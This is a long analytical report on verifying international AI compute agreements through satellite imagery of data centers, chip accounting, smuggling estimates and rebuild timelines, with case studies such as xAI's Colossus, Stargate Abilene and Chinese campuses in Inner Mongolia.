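| Backup generators | About 50 centimetres | Narrow boxes in even rows, without fans | Little to recognise except their arrangement |
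| Cooling towers | About 50 centimetres | Blocks with large round fan openings | Analysts cannot see how fast the fans turn |
| Air-cooled chillers | 30 centimetres or finer | Boxes with a grid of small fans | The fans are too small for coarser images |

The first site was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. An image from May 2024, five months before the company announced the project, showed two fenced construction yards but nothing that identified the site as a future data center. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth that later proved to be a road.

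Khazna's next announcement, on 21 April 2025, did not fit the images. It reported that the steel structures were complete, but eighteen days earlier the foundations had not yet reached the eastern end of the building. Images from May and June show workers still adding to the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but given the later images, it is hard to find a meaning that would have been true of the whole building in April.

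Khazna had also promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The frame was still unfinished in August, so that date was no longer realistic, and the company had by then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Although the images could disprove the early date, they are consistent with completion in December 2026 or some months earlier or later, so they could not confirm the new date.

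The second site was xAI's original Colossus data center in Memphis, where aerial photographs had revealed the surplus gas turbines. The Federation of American Scientists also used the site to estimate power supply. The local utility had published an annotated image showing an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. A third substation, physically about as large as the planned one, later appeared, so its analyst inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site supported this estimate.

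The inference was sensible, but it depended on the utility having labelled a similar substation nearby. Without that label, the images would have shown only that xAI was getting a lot more power. Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment at Colossus were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published capacity of 300 MW but is too wide to confirm it.

### Chip numbers, chip types and power use

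Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellite images could do much to track the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image. According to the study, photographs cannot show the hardware inside a building, but they can independently verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

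The reply is convincing about construction and partly convincing about power. Heim and Pilz were sceptical about power consumption, but cooling equipment indicates only the most a site could consume, which can be much more than it actually does. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and a site with many empty racks would use even less. This gap would be less of a problem for a treaty that limited capacity than for one that limited use.

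The objection largely holds for chips. The chip type at Abilene came from company statements, and for most other sites it is inferred from what the owner was buying. Identifying the chips is hardest at a campus in Ulanqab, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives the campus 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is only a possible owner and user of those chips.

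If the campus instead held chips like those at Abilene, which provide about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the same buildings and cooling would support about 273,000 H100-equivalents. A wrong guess about the chips could therefore more than double the estimate of computing capacity, while the power estimate is usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4. A limit expressed in megawatts would avoid this problem, but it would allow a state to increase its computing capacity by installing better chips.

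### Thermal images of working data centers

Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete before they were running, and a thermal image might have shown whether they were operating. SatVu promoted this use of thermal imaging with its picture of a Texas bitcoin mine. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that the company's satellites capture the moment when a data center's cooling starts up and its computing load rises. The satellites cannot provide the continuous oversight regardless of weather that SatVu also promises, because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared and a satellite can image a site only when it passes overhead.

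The bitcoin mine image also calls for caution, because it was about two years old when SatVu released it on 16 December 2025 as a view of "near-real-time activity". It came from HotSat-1, which operated only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported the week of the release that the satellite's camera had failed. SatVu had no satellite in orbit that could have taken a newer image.

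Its successor, HotSat-2, began commercial service on 29 June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). The reseller UP42's page *SatVu* shows a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene. A single image proves little, but researchers could use a series to test whether each building at the Stargate site warmed up at about the time Oracle reported it as operational, and whether the finished but idle ones stayed cool.

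Nobody appears to have published an independent test of this kind. The closest work from outside the industry is a poster by Friedland (2025), which uses free thermal data from the Landsat 8 satellite to study heat from data centers. Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 metres across, which is far too coarse to distinguish a chiller from the roof beneath it.

The *Vulcan Holiday Update* from SynMax, a company that sells data on construction projects, describes thermal drone flights over two data center campuses in Virginia in December 2025. SynMax changed the recorded status of projects where the heat readings disagreed with its records. This suggests that heat readings can correct a mistaken start date, although SynMax is reporting on data it sells. The flights are also weak evidence of what a satellite could do, because drones fly much closer to the buildings.

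### Dependence on open records, and coverage in China

When Epoch AI launched its directory in November 2025, it tracked 13 sites in the United States, with about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, the share had risen to 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for 6 November 2026, is 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI derives it by comparing the mapped sites with estimated chip sales. In late November, the directory grew to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

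These percentages do not measure how well satellites detect data centers. The analysts choose which sites to study, prioritize large ones and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. They also acknowledge that they may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which together could have a lot of computing capacity. A government with more analysts could map more sites, but it would still be unclear how many it could have found without a tip.

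Permits are most useful for learning what an owner plans to build and, sometimes, who the owner is. They can show how many buildings are planned long before there is anything to photograph. But governments vary in how much they publish, and plans change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, as described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Even a full set of documents may not show who rents the chips, since cloud companies often keep those contracts secret.

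A Huawei campus in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, better shows what satellite tracking can do where Western-style permits are not available. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. It treats water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears over the fans as signs that buildings were running. The smears appear because the satellite camera records different colours at slightly different times, and the fan blades move in between. Both are more direct signs of operation than parked cars, though they do not reveal how hard the computers are working.

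Even there, the analysts needed public sources. A local government announcement helped them date the completion of one building, and they estimated the number of chips from a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. For a planned building, they relied on a report that it could hold 100,000 AI chips. A state that wanted to conceal the campus's capacity could suppress such reports far more easily than it could hide the cooling towers.

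China remains thinly covered. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a set of charts based on Epoch AI's data, includes 86 sites, only three of them Chinese. Horinger and Ulanqab together have 391 MW, or about 2.5 percent of the IT power in the latest directory. Yet China has around 11 percent of the world's AI computing capacity measured by power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which takes the figure from Epoch AI's data on chip owners.

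If the directory covers 45 percent of world capacity, these two campuses represent roughly a tenth of China's capacity. This calculation is crude because it mixes estimates by power and by computing speed, and some Chinese-owned chips may be in other countries. Doubling the mapped capacity to allow for other Chinese sites would raise the share to only about a fifth. Some of the gap reflects Epoch AI's early focus on the United States, so the gap does not show that the remaining Chinese sites are hard to see from space.

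## Searching for undeclared clusters: classifier tests and chip counts

Epoch AI's analysts usually have a tip, such as a press release or a permit, before they open a satellite image. An observer who suspects an undeclared facility may have none, and then has to check every building that could hold a cluster and correctly reject almost all of them. This means judging tens of thousands of buildings rather than one known site, so even a small error rate can produce far more false leads than real sites.

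Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news story, rumour or database. The Federation of American Scientists says that no comprehensive public database of data center locations exists. Searchers therefore lack a complete list they could use to rule out innocent sites, and a complete set of examples to train software to recognize data centers.

Worldwide satellite searches work for some kinds of structure. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) maps commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines across the world from high-resolution images taken in the second quarter of 2024, and dates their construction as far back as October 2017. The researchers trained their software on examples from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. They used a second model to remove objects that the software had wrongly flagged, and they count this filtering among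 the main burdens of making any such map. A search for data centers would probably need more filtering, because data centers look like warehouses from above and solar farms are more distinctive.

### Clymer's satellite-image classifier

The 10 MW detection floor that Koopmanschap and Barten propose depends heavily on a classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. The program sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. It missed no site above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

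Koopmanschap and Barten report neither the number of large sites in the sample nor a false-alarm rate. Without the sample size, the perfect score on large sites is hard to interpret. A classifier that misses one large site in ten would still find every site in a sample of ten about 35 percent of the time, but almost never in a sample of a hundred. The four misses are also weak evidence, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The test still makes it likely that large sites are easier to recognise than small ones.

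The missing false-alarm rate is the bigger gap. A program that labelled every building a data center would also recognise 100 percent of the sites above 10 MW. Classifiers usually give each image a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which an image counts as a hit. Lowering the cut-off finds more data centers but also flags more warehouses. Anyone planning a search needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the same cut-off, measured on ordinary buildings in the country being searched, because a program trained mostly on American sites may misclassify Chinese substations with roofs.

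Clymer could also test the classifier only on data centers with known locations. Nobody has measured how far the hit rate would fall if a state tried to disguise its sites.

Even a perfect classifier would find data centers in general, not undeclared AI clusters. Hundreds of data centers each drew more than 10 MW in 2023, and most of them were not used to train AI. An observer could exclude the sites that a state had declared, but would need further evidence of what kind of chips every other data center held.

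### Base rates and second signals

A made-up example shows how quickly false leads accumulate. Suppose that a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to hold a cluster and that ten of them do. A classifier recognises all ten but also flags 1 percent of the others. One percent of 99,990 is about 1,000, so the analysts receive about 1,010 leads, and only ten of them are real. The general rule is:

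share of leads that are real = (real sites × hit rate) ÷ (real sites × hit rate + other buildings × false-alarm rate)

For half of the leads in this example to be real, the classifier could flag no more than one ordinary building in 10,000. Searching all commercial buildings in the United States, instead of only the large ones, would produce far more false leads. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 60,000 buildings.

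A thousand leads is still a manageable number for a government. If each lead takes an analyst two days and a sharper image, a hundred analysts can finish in about a month. Buildings that remain suspicious afterwards are harder to resolve, because an observer with no right to inspect cannot go inside.

A second signal helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. The table adds two more signals to the example, each of which keeps 90 percent of the real sites and 5 percent of the false leads.

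| Signals required | Real sites left | False leads left | Share of leads that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 10 | 1,000 | 1 percent |
| Images and a second signal | 9 | 50 | 15 percent |
| Images and two further signals | 8 | 2 or 3 | About 75 percent |

The shorter list leaves out two of the ten real sites. If a single undeclared cluster would be a serious breach, analysts should use the extra signals to decide which buildings to examine first and keep the rest on file.

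The table also assumes that the signals are independent, which is optimistic for heat and electricity. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false leads are bitcoin mines, cold stores and factories that resemble a data center in both respects. All 200 would pass an electricity-load check, along with 5 percent of the other 800, leaving 240 false leads instead of 50. Customs records or a report from an employee would be more independent, because they depend on what someone bought or saw rather than on how the building gets rid of its heat.

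Later searches should take less work than the first. Analysts need to recheck a cleared warehouse only if something about it changes, so they can concentrate on new buildings and new equipment. This is a reason to build a baseline before an agreement takes effect. The baseline would not help find clusters that a state had installed by then in buildings the analysts had wrongly cleared.

### Counting chips

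Chip accounting avoids the search for buildings altogether, because it works by subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips at known sites − chips in stock, in transit or scrapped

This method also covers chips in storage, which draw no power and would let a state rebuild quickly.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, does part of this by tracing chips to the companies that own them. Epoch first estimates how many chips each vendor has delivered, mainly from the vendor's reported revenue but also from industry analysts and press reports. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn values and publishes the median and a 90 percent range.

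The count leaves out chips that vendors have made but not yet sold. It includes chips that server assemblers have received, even though data centers may not switch them on for months. Chips that an AI developer rents count as the cloud company's. The dataset can therefore indicate who controls the hardware, but not who trains models on it.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a version of the dataset with a total of 20.2 million chips, though the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents and roughly a quarter of the world's computing power, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Of the 20.2 million, named companies owned 15.7 million, or 78 percent, Chinese customers as a group owned 1.12 million, and "other" owners had 3.36 million. An inspector counts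 physical chips, and has to know the model of each before comparing the count with such a total.

### What the untraced remainder says about hidden clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The reasoning is sound, since a hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing, but the limit is very high. A million would fill a hundred clusters of 10,000.

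The limit is also less firm than it looks, because any error in the estimated totals carries over into the remainder. Epoch AI estimates that Google has between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents of its own AI chips, called TPUs. That range spans 1.4 million, more than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten regard as missing. Bookkeeping can cause errors of similar size. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated both that category and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents.

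Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI did not try to record which countries the chips are in, and its separate directory of data centers covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. A company known to own a million chips could keep some of them in a building that no outsider has identified. The Chinese chips are the least well documented because the dataset groups their owners together, yet an American observer of an agreement with China would care about them most.

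Other evidence suggests that the remainder greatly overstates how much computing power anyone could be hiding. The "other" owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, as well as national laboratories and ordinary firms that run their own models. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave probably owned more computing power at the end of 2025 than xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents. If so, CoreWeave, a well-known company, accounts for about a fifth of the category. A government that could demand vendors' sales records would shrink the remainder much further than researchers can with public sources.

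The total also grows so quickly that any count soon goes out of date. In January 2026 it was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million during 2026, more than the total in the version of the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It also reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of the year. The Nvidia forecast averages about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month. If 1 percent of those went unrecorded, enough chips for almost two clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents would go missing every month.

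### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how many chips can get past authorities who are looking for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Even the low end of the range would be enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

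The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from known cases of diversion, in which chips left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press reports describe cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of the total. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Press reports say that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

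To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI has to guess what share authorities and reporters detect. It assumes about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 80 percent, the 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000, and at 10 percent it would imply 2.8 million. After discounts for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China, this method's middle estimate is 530,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate, and more court cases will not reduce it much unless researchers also find out how many smugglers are never caught.

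The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who do not go through a dealer.

| Estimate | Period | Middle value (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
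| Epoch AI, from resale in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |

The estimates in the table are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. ChinaTalk's figure builds on an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI's resale calculation takes its structure and some of its assumptions from the same source. Epoch AI's two methods also share several cases. Averaging the two methods narrows the combined range but does not remove the errors they share, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

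Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents through a single country. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, including goods that only pass through a port. The method also depends on China still publishing its import figures.

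Many buyers of smuggled chips may be ordinary companies that run them openly rather than in secret clusters, since selling the chips is legal in China. Smuggling makes chip accounting difficult because the records end with a middleman. The vendor sold these chips, so the world total already includes them under whichever buyer placed the order, most likely in the "other" category. If all of them are in that category, they make up between a tenth and a half of its chips.

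The cases also show that a manufacturer can help with chip accounting, at least on a small scale. Nvidia had sales records and could catalogue the machines at Megaspeed's sites, so it could compare the hardware there with what Megaspeed had bought. But a visit from the vendor is not enough by itself. Epoch AI's smuggling cases include an order of 2,400 chips, even though Nvidia had sent staff to check the installation because the order was so large.

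### Chips made in China

Records from Nvidia and its customers do not cover chips that a state makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Its middle estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will ship, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

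An agreement would limit absolute amounts, so 4 percent could matter even if it is negligible for economic competition. At the middle estimate, one year of Huawei's production would fill 88 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. If production were 6 percent of Nvidia's expected output, it would fill almost 140.

How well outsiders can estimate this production depends on where the parts come from. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly, and Huawei cannot get enough of it. Epoch AI therefore builds up its 2026 estimate from each source of memory:

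| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 (middle estimate) |
|---|---|
| Memory of a simpler type, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and another Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and its makers or their governments might have records of the sales. The rest use memory from companies subject only to Chinese authority. As Chinese memory production grows, foreign records will cover a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

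An observer could watch the Chinese chip factories from space, because they are large, few and well known. But satellite images cannot show what share of the chips on each wafer work. This share, called the yield, varies a lot on new production lines, so two factories that look the same could differ greatly in output. Reliable production figures would require access to the factories or to their records.

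### The case for tracking chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers but expect to learn more from monitoring chips. They argue that hidden data centers may be hard to detect, that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and that only a few companies can make them. Distributed training strengthens the case for monitoring chips, because many sites can train one model together while each is too small to detect.

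Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They argue that as the permitted amount of computing power shrinks, searches get harder, but chip tracking loses much less effectiveness because it follows every chip, whatever the size of its cluster. They also point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, observers only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement begins. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to its main methods.

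The narrow supply chain is the best of these arguments today, but it is weakening. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI's figures for 2026 already include the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC. China's output is still small, but it is the part of the supply chain that matters most if China is the state being monitored.

Tracking also requires far more cooperation than taking photographs, though not always from the monitored state.

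| Step | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|
| Estimating total production from company accounts and trade data | Nobody's, as long as companies and states keep publishing |
| Recording each chip from the factory to its first owner | Manufacturers and their governments; the monitored state's if it makes its own chips |
| Finding chips that middlemen divert | Vendors and the customs services of transit countries |
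| Declaring existing chips and letting inspectors count them | The monitored state's |
| Keeping counted chips in place with cameras and repeat visits | The monitored state's |
| Having chips report their own location | Manufacturers', for the design; the monitored state's, to install and not tamper with them |

Location reports would reduce the need for visits. Servers around the world would send messages to a chip and time its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can rule out a move to another continent, but not to the next building. Scher and Thiergart think the main danger is that someone extracts the secret key that proves a chip's identity, because another device could then answer in its place. They expect existing chips to need an additional processor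 or better security before such reports could be trusted.

An observer whom the monitored state keeps out can take only the first three steps, which work best for new chips from foreign factories. If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea began recording every chip they made, they could know fairly well how many had gone to each buyer since then. They would know much less about the tens of millions of H100-equivalents that vendors had already delivered. A state joining the agreement would declare its share of those, but outsiders could check the declaration only against estimates that may be wrong by a million or more.

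## Construction records: how fast a cluster can be rebuilt or expanded

A state that left a hundred thousand chips out of its declaration would need somewhere to run them. How soon it could start depends on what else it had kept, such as a suitable building, a power connection and cooling equipment. Outsiders who know which of these the state has can roughly estimate how long it would take to rebuild, using the records of companies that built clusters quickly. Without that knowledge, their estimate could range from a few days to several years.

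Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center, but the rest of the facility takes up most of the construction time. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites estimates that IT equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost, and adds that the chips typically arrive at the end of construction. An agreement that removed the chips but left the buildings would therefore remove most of the investment but leave the parts that take longest to replace.

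A state could rebuild or expand a cluster by switching idle chips back on, returning stored chips to an intact building, installing chips it already has at a new site, replacing old chips with faster ones, or starting with neither chips nor power. The public records mostly describe new sites. Companies have had little reason to shut down a large AI cluster and restart it, and nobody seems to have published how long that takes.

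### The fastest documented builds

xAI's original Colossus cluster in Memphis is the best documented fast build. The company moved into a vacant Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up a new building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated log that draws on satellite images and company statements, begins with a new road on the site on 24 April 2024. It puts 25,000 H100-equivalents in operation on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September, which is 109 and 131 days after the road appeared. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* gives xAI's own figure for the first system as about 122 days. The two counts agree well, given that the company and the analysts may have started the clock on different days.

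xAI and Epoch AI agree less about the expansion that followed. xAI says it doubled the cluster to around 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days. Epoch AI dates this step to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000, because on that day xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. The difference may arise because xAI counted until the chips were in place and Epoch AI counted until they were in use. SemiAnalysis notes a lag between the day a data center is ready and the day its chips are running.

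Temporary power made the first 131 days possible. The local utility expected Colossus to draw as much as 150 MW, according to Fortune (2024), but the site's existing substation could supply only 8 MW. Mobile generators arrived in June 2024, about three months before the cluster started, according to a project profile by the energy data firm Cleanview. xAI also ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider too unusual to represent other projects. A government breaking an agreement would find this easier than xAI did, because it could waive its own permit requirements.

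xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet (93,000 square metres) for Colossus 2 in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing beside it to 28 February. The table lists the stages that followed, with the last column calculated by subtraction. Many of the dates are when satellite images were taken, so a stage may have finished somewhat earlier than the table shows.

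| Date | H100-equivalents in operation | IT power | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 19 October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 233 |
| 6 April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 169 |
| 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 70 |

Outside observers disagreed about when the first stage began operating. Bisnow, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that 200 MW was running six months after the purchase, in about September. In an image from 8 September, Epoch AI's analysts counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were not yet fully connected. They therefore dated the start to 19 October, when the turbines looked ready, about six weeks later than a date based on the chillers alone.

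The later stages were also visible in advance. In January 2026 an array of large cooling fans beside the building looked almost complete, and two more arrays were under construction. The capacity served by the first array was in use by early April. An observer already watching the site could therefore have had nearly three months' notice of the second stage.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which set a record in September 2024, is no longer a large project. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and xAI added more than 500,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in the last ten weeks of the table. If the industry kept its crews and suppliers, it could probably rebuild a cluster of the 2024 size faster than xAI first built it. But after several years of a strict agreement, many of those crews and suppliers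 would have moved to other work.

### New buildings

Even a company in a hurry needs about a year to build a cluster without an existing factory or warehouse. The first phase of Stargate Abilene took thirteen months to energise, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Google took about 28 months in Omaha, from the first land clearing in November 2021 to the estimated opening of the first building. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning.

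Phillips-Robins and colleagues also calculated averages from Epoch AI's records of 20 American sites, some of which had not yet opened. Sites that mainly used their own generators averaged 13 months from the start of the project to first operation, while those that relied on the grid averaged 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues for grid connections have grown since the earlier sites opened, and because Epoch AI may have chosen unusually large and fast projects. They assume another year before a 100 MW site runs at full capacity.

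That correction makes sense for an investor, who loses money if a project opens late. A treaty monitor has to avoid the opposite mistake, believing that a rival needs 30 months when it needs eight, so the fastest builds matter more than the average, even if they are unrepresentative. The study's final figures are also judgements informed by examples, not calculated from a formula, and those for countries other than the United States are given with only moderate to low confidence.

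Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time to first operation, averaged over the two ways of supplying power, at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. China is not among the ten countries in their model, but they describe its government as able to override local opposition and fast-track permits, and say it has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. This suggests that China could build at least as fast as the United States, but it is not a measurement.

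### Power connections, transformers and turbines

Getting power is the slowest part of building most new sites. The following waits come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who draw on industry sources and the International Energy Agency.

| Item | Reported wait |
|---|---|
| Large transformers in North America | More than two years on average, and up to five |
| Gas turbines of about 50 MW or more | Two to three years or more |
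| On-site power for an American data center | Typically one to two years |
| Fuel cells | Three to four months, at a much higher cost |
| Grid connection in the United States | One to three years, and up to seven in northern Virginia |
| Grid connection in Germany | Up to seven years |
| Grid connection in the Netherlands | Up to ten years |

A state could get equipment sooner than these waits suggest, because they result from many customers competing for the same equipment. A government could move its own project to the front of the queue, take transformers and generators from other users, or order equipment before signing the agreement. If the agreement stopped the construction of large data centers everywhere, the queues would shrink, and a violator could get turbines more easily than xAI did.

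A state can also avoid the wait by using a factory that already has a large power connection. OpenAI's planned data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will likely draw on the grid because the Foxconn plant there already has a connected substation, according to Epoch AI. Anyone estimating how quickly a state could rebuild would therefore have to consider idle factories with large power connections as well as closed data centers. No public inventory of such factories appears to exist, and a substation beside a car plant is not suspicious.

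An agreement could slow rebuilding by requiring states to remove transformers and cooling equipment from closed sites, as well as chips. The transformers and cooling equipment are outdoors at most large sites, so satellite images could show whether they had been removed or replaced. The chips matter more for computing capacity, but an outside observer can't see whether they are there.

### Idle clusters and stored chips

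The fastest way to add computing capacity is to switch on an idle cluster. The building, network and cooling plant are in place, so the operator mainly has to restore power, test the equipment and replace whatever has failed. With a working power connection, this might take days or weeks, though that range is assumed, not documented. It could take much longer if the utility has since given the site's grid capacity to another customer.

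The closest recorded event is a change of user at Colossus 1. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of the site's capacity, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, with access within the month. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the cluster by 1 June. The analysts found no major changes to the data center in satellite images between February and mid-June, apart from solar panels next to it. The cluster was already running, so the case is little evidence of how long a restart takes. But it does show that a working cluster can pass from one developer to another within weeks without major changes visible in satellite images.

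Returning stored chips to an intact building takes longer, because workers have to mount the servers, connect them to the cooling and rebuild the network. Construction records suggest roughly how long. Stargate Abilene received its first chips in June 2025, and Crusoe announced at the end of September, about three months later, that the first phase was live. At Colossus 1, the number of H100-equivalents in operation rose from 25,000 to 100,000 in 22 days, although workers may have installed many of those chips earlier.

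When Epoch AI has no better information, it assumes 150 days between the completion of a building's roof and its first operation. That period covers installing the racks and network, but also interior work that an intact building would already have. One to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate for reinstalling a cluster of around 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state that had kept the original cables, racks and staff together would probably be near the lower end.

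From above, the only signs of this work might be deliveries and parked cars, which any data center has. The removal of the chips from storage would be a much earlier sign, and inspectors or cameras at a declared warehouse could notice it immediately. Satellites would help little there, because a few trucks leaving a warehouse are not unusual. A remote observer would also miss the removal of chips the state had never declared.

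### Faster chips in existing buildings

A state can expand its computing capacity much faster than its power supply by installing newer chips. In Epoch AI's projection for Google Omaha, computing capacity grows 4.5-fold between September 2026 and the third quarter of 2028, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, while IT power grows only 1.7-fold, from 237 to 395 MW.

Google would have to build two more data halls for this, so the projection doesn't show growth without construction. Comparing the buildings is more informative, because each has the same 79 MW of IT power but the later ones hold far more computing capacity. The last column shows the differences between successive totals in Epoch AI's entry.

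| Omaha building | Estimated opening | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| Building 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| Building 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| Building 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| Building 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

If Google refilled the first three buildings with the chips projected for the fifth, they would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, six times their present capacity, without new buildings or additional power. This is an upper bound, because newer chips produce more heat per rack and older halls may not be able to cool them. It also depends on Epoch AI's assumptions about what Google will install in 2028. But the three buildings already open differ by a factor of almost three, which is enough to matter for a treaty limit.

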